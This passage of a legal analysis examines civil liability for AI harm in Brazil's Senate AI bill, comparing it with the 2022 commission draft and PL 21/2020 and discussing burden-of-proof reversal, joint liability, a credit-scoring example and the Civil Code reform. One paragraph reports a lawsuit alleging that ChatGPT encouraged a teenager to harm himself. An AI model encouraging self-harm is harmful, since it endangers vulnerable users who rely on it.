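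A court may also have no risk classification to start from. The draft required suppliers to classify their systems, whereas Article 12 of the Senate text only says that they may. In a 2026 technical note, CGI.br, the committee that coordinates internet governance in Brazil, said it was contradictory to base a law on risk but make the risk assessment optional. It proposed a compulsory assessment, simplified for smaller companies and low-impact systems. The note does not discuss the liability articles, but without an assessment, a judge applying them would have to establish the degree of risk years later, from records that the company never had to create.

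### Article 37: when the judge must reverse the burden

Under Article 37, the judge "shall reverse the burden of proof" (*inverterá o ônus da prova*) if the victim is *hipossuficiente* or if the way the AI system works makes it "excessively onerous" for the victim to prove the requirements of civil liability.

A machine translation of the bill renders *hipossuficiente* as "underprivileged", which wrongly suggests that the party must be poor. In Brazilian procedure the word describes a party at a serious disadvantage in proving its case, often because it lacks technical knowledge or information. A wealthy engineer could qualify if the company alone has the system's logs.

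Article 6, VIII of the Consumer Defense Code lets judges reverse the burden of proof at their discretion, but only for consumers. Article 37 of the Senate bill requires the reversal for any victim once its conditions are met. It omits the consumer code's ground of a plausible allegation and adds difficulty of proof caused by the AI system itself. Since Article 35 preserves the bill's other rules, consumers could rely on both provisions.

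Mulholland (2026), in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, calls this reversal of the burden of proof the chapter's most significant innovation. It is less novel for harm involving personal data because, as she notes, Article 42, § 2 of the data protection law already lets a judge reverse the burden when proof would be excessively onerous for the person whose data a company processed. Article 37 turns that power into a duty and extends it to cases without personal data, such as a robot that injures someone.

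The victim still has to establish the facts that justify reversing the burden of proof. Article 37 does not specify which requirements then pass to the defendant. A judge would probably still require the victim to prove the loss, for which the victim usually has invoices or medical records, and to prove that the defendant developed or used the system. The judge could shift the burden on fault and causation to the defendant, since the company often holds the evidence on both.

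Article 37 is the most important difference from the commission's draft. The draft's presumption of fault was automatic, so victims of lower-risk systems could count on it before suing, but on the more natural reading it did not cover causation. Article 37 is less predictable because a judge must decide in each case, but it applies at every level of risk and can also cover causation.

Both effects would matter to a woman rejected by a biased recruitment system. The draft guaranteed that strict liability would apply to her claim, but left her to prove that she was rejected because of the bias. Under the Senate text she loses that guarantee, but the employer may have to prove that it would have rejected her even without the bias. If causation is the only difficult point in her case, the Senate text is better for her.

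Mulholland objects that the article has no criteria for how much technical difficulty is enough to reverse the burden of proof. She expects this to favour victims who can afford experts, because a victim may need expert evidence just to show that a system is too opaque to examine. She also describes reversal as only a possibility, which understates the article's mandatory wording, though judges would have considerable discretion in deciding whether the conditions are met.

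Reversing the burden of proof can also place it on a company that has no better access to the evidence than the victim. Mulholland discusses a case that the São Paulo Court of Justice decided on 31 October 2024. A professional voice-over artist had sued a shopping centre's retailers' association, alleging that an advertisement made with Microsoft Azure used his voice without permission. The trial judge dismissed the claim on the ground that AI had generated the voice. The appeal court annulled that judgment and ordered an expert comparison of the voices, holding that using a commercial AI tool did not release the association from its duty of care.

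Mulholland points out that the artist could hardly prove that the model's training data included his voice. But an association of shopkeepers that did not train the model would have similar difficulty showing that the data excluded it. Under Article 373 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a judge who redistributes the burden may not give a party a task that is impossible or excessively difficult. Article 37 of the bill has no such limit, so courts would have to decide whether to read one into it. Article 32 requires developers of general-purpose systems to cooperate with companies that build services on them, with the stated aims of reducing risks and respecting rights, but it does not expressly require developers to supply evidence for a lawsuit.

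### An illustration: a faulty credit score

This example is invented and does not come from Maranhão. A lender uses a credit-scoring system that confuses an applicant with a defaulter of the same name. The lender ignores a warning that the match is uncertain and refuses the loan. The applicant loses R$100,000 on a contract that depended on the loan. An expert attributes 70% of the cause to the system's supplier and 30% to the lender, which is the operator.

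In one version, the applicant is a consumer buying a home. In the other, the applicant is a sole trader who owns a small bakery and wants the loan for new ovens, and the court decides that the consumer code does not apply. The table does not cover special laws on credit records and personal data.

| Text | Victim | What the victim must prove | From whom the victim can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL 21/2020 | Consumer | Harm and causation; the companies must disprove a defect | Disputed: R$100,000 from either company, or R$70,000 from the supplier and R$30,000 from the lender |
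| PL 21/2020 | Bakery | Harm, causation and fault, unless the activity is inherently risky | R$100,000 from either company, if both are liable |
| 2022 draft | Consumer | Harm and causation; the companies must disprove a defect | R$100,000 from either company |
| 2022 draft | Bakery | Harm and causation | Disputed: R$100,000 from either company, or R$70,000 from the supplier and R$30,000 from the lender |
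| Senate text | Consumer | Harm; also causation, unless the judge reverses the burden; the companies must disprove a defect | R$100,000 from either company |
| Senate text | Bakery | Harm; also causation and fault, unless the judge reverses the burden or, for fault, the activity is inherently risky | R$100,000 from either company, if both are liable |

The consumer's position changes little, because all three texts retain the Consumer Defense Code. The dispute under PL 21/2020 arises from its consumer paragraph, which made companies liable without fault, but only up to their effective participation in the harmful event. The paragraph also required compliance with the code, whose rule of joint liability is hard to reconcile with that limit.

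The baker's position changes much more. Under PL 21/2020, the baker has to show carelessness inside two companies. The draft removed that task because its high-risk list included credit scoring. But that entry referred to natural persons. If the baker had set up a limited company, the loan application would, on a literal reading, have fallen outside the entry, and the companies could have escaped liability by proving due care.

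Under the Senate text, the baker cannot be sure that strict liability would apply, even as a sole trader. CGI.br found that the new high-risk list omits automated credit analysis and recommended adding it, because credit scores affect home loans, insurance and sometimes recruitment, and can discriminate. The baker could argue that Article 14 still covers credit, because it includes decisions about access to essential private services. If the court disagreed, the baker would have a weaker argument that the lender's activity is inherently risky and would probably depend on Article 37.

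A sector-specific statute could help the baker. If the wrong score came from a credit bureau covered by Law 12.414 of 2011, Article 16 of that law makes the database, the source of the information and the business that consulted it strictly and jointly liable. Articles 36 and 39 of the Senate text would preserve this rule. A victim's lawyer would therefore have to look for such a statute before relying on the Civil Code.

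### Joint liability or liability by share

The disputed amounts in the draft come from an ambiguous phrase in Article 27, § 1, "to the extent of their participation in the damage". If the phrase limits what each company owes the victim, the baker recovers only the lender's R$30,000 when the supplier is bankrupt. If it only governs how the companies divide the cost between them, the baker recovers everything from the lender, which bears the supplier's R$70,000. Liability by share also makes the baker's claim depend on the expert's percentages, which may be little more than guesses when several firms trained and adapted the system.

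Mulholland reads the phrase as liability in proportion to each company's contribution. The wording supports this reading, and so does Article 265 of the Civil Code, under which joint liability must come from statute or agreement and courts may not presume it. The joint liability rule in Article 942 of the same code supports the opposite reading, as do the draft's requirement of full compensation and its preservation of rights under other laws. The second reading seems preferable, because a rule for dangerous systems should not leave victims worse off than the general law does. But the draft is ambiguous enough that a court could reasonably choose either.

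The Senate's liability chapter omits the phrase, so the joint liability rules of the two codes apply on their own. Mulholland regards the omission as a loss. In her view, the draft at least recognised that developers, model trainers, infrastructure providers and operators can all contribute to harm, whereas the general rules were not made for such chains of actors.

Her concern about fairness between companies is reasonable, particularly for a small Brazilian business that uses a foreign developer's model. But companies can address it through their contracts and claims against each other. If each were liable only for its share, the victim, who had no part in choosing the supplier, would bear the risk of a company's bankruptcy.

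### Criticism and defence of the Senate's choice

Mulholland's main criticism is that Articles 35 and 36 are redundant, because the Civil Code and the Consumer Defense Code would apply to AI even without them. She argues that because the Senate left the liability regime to be determined case by case, judges will have to develop the standards for AI, and their decisions are likely to be fragmented and contradictory.

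Her emphasis has changed since the commission's 2022 hearing, where she opposed legislating on liability and considered a two-tier scheme premature. In her article, she now calls the abandonment of the commission's two tiers a setback. She still does not claim that special legislation is always better than general law, but thinks a chapter on AI liability should deal with causation, chains of companies and prevention.

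She argues that the draft's tiers encouraged companies to assess risks and document their decisions in order to manage their liability. This incentive is clear under presumed fault, where the records could serve as a defence, but less direct under strict liability, where they could not. Under the Senate text, companies have lost some of the financial incentive to prevent harm, but they must still carry out impact assessments for high-risk systems.

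She also contrasts Brazil with the European Union, whose AI Act classifies systems by risk. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the Act uses these categories to set compliance duties, not to determine who pays damages, and the European Commission abandoned its separate proposal for an AI liability directive in 2025. The Senate text likewise keeps risk categories for compliance.

She explains the change as serving economic interests opposed to stricter liability. She infers this from the content of the new rules and does not identify a company or amendment behind them. The Senate's solution also resembles the recommendation of most of the 2022 panel to rely on existing law, so industry pressure is not the only plausible explanation.

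Her article is strongest on causation, where she discusses a lawsuit against OpenAI. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued the company in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to harm himself. She doubts that the usual theories of causation can resolve such a case, because a generative system selects its output by probability and a human act came between the output and the death.

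She suggests instead presuming causation if the victim proves the harm and shows that the defendant's activity created a risk of which that harm is a typical consequence. Statistics could help establish the probability. In the credit example, an audit might show that the system often confuses people who share a name. The baker could then rely on that pattern without reconstructing the individual decision.

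Such a presumption would be more predictable than Article 37 because victims would know what they need to prove. But a pattern of errors does not show that a particular refusal was one of them, so the lender should be able to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that it would have refused the bakery because of its debts alone. Article 37 already allows a judge to reach much the same result, though it does not specify how.

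The argument for the Senate's approach is that the general law can adapt. Mulholland quotes Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva, who argued in 2019 that new questions about technology do not necessarily need new legal solutions. The São Paulo voice case gives them some support, because the appeal court used ordinary duties of care to reject the excuse that AI had done it, and then ordered the evidence it needed. Mulholland instead treats the case as evidence of a gap in the law. She accepts that the Senate's caution is understandable and wants to preserve Article 37. She also supports Article 38, which keeps companies liable for harm to third parties during supervised trials.

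Industry has reasons both to welcome and to dislike this solution. In its study of the Senate text, FIEMG (2025), the federation of industries of Minas Gerais, called for clear regulation that promotes innovation without compromising safety or fundamental rights. Companies outside consumer law benefit because the bill no longer makes them automatically liable for every high-risk system, however careful they are. But Article 36 gives them little clarity, because they cannot know in advance which regime a judge will choose. It also lacks the separate degrees of responsibility for developers and operators that the telecommunications industry requested at the July 2024 hearing.

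### The Chamber's version and the Civil Code reform

The Chamber could still rewrite these articles. When Mulholland submitted her article in May 2026, Articles 35 to 39 were still the liability provisions before the deputies. No new liability wording from the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had become public by early December. CGI.br has asked the Chamber to allow enough time between publishing Ribeiro's version and holding the final vote.

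PL 4/2025, a broad reform of the Civil Code, could change the outcome without amending the AI bill. It was introduced by Rodrigo Pacheco, who also introduced the commission's draft. Because Article 36 refers to the Civil Code, any change to the code's general rules on damages would also apply to AI.

As introduced, PL 4/2025 would extend liability for the acts of others to harm caused by technology under a person's control. Its chapter on AI would require the law to attribute liability to a natural person or legal entity, with full compensation for the harm. It does not specify whether liability for AI specifically is strict or fault-based, and it leaves specific legislation to regulate AI in areas important to fundamental rights. If Congress passed both bills in their present form, the AI law would refer judges to the Civil Code for the liability regime, and the Civil Code would refer them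 back to special legislation for much of the detail.
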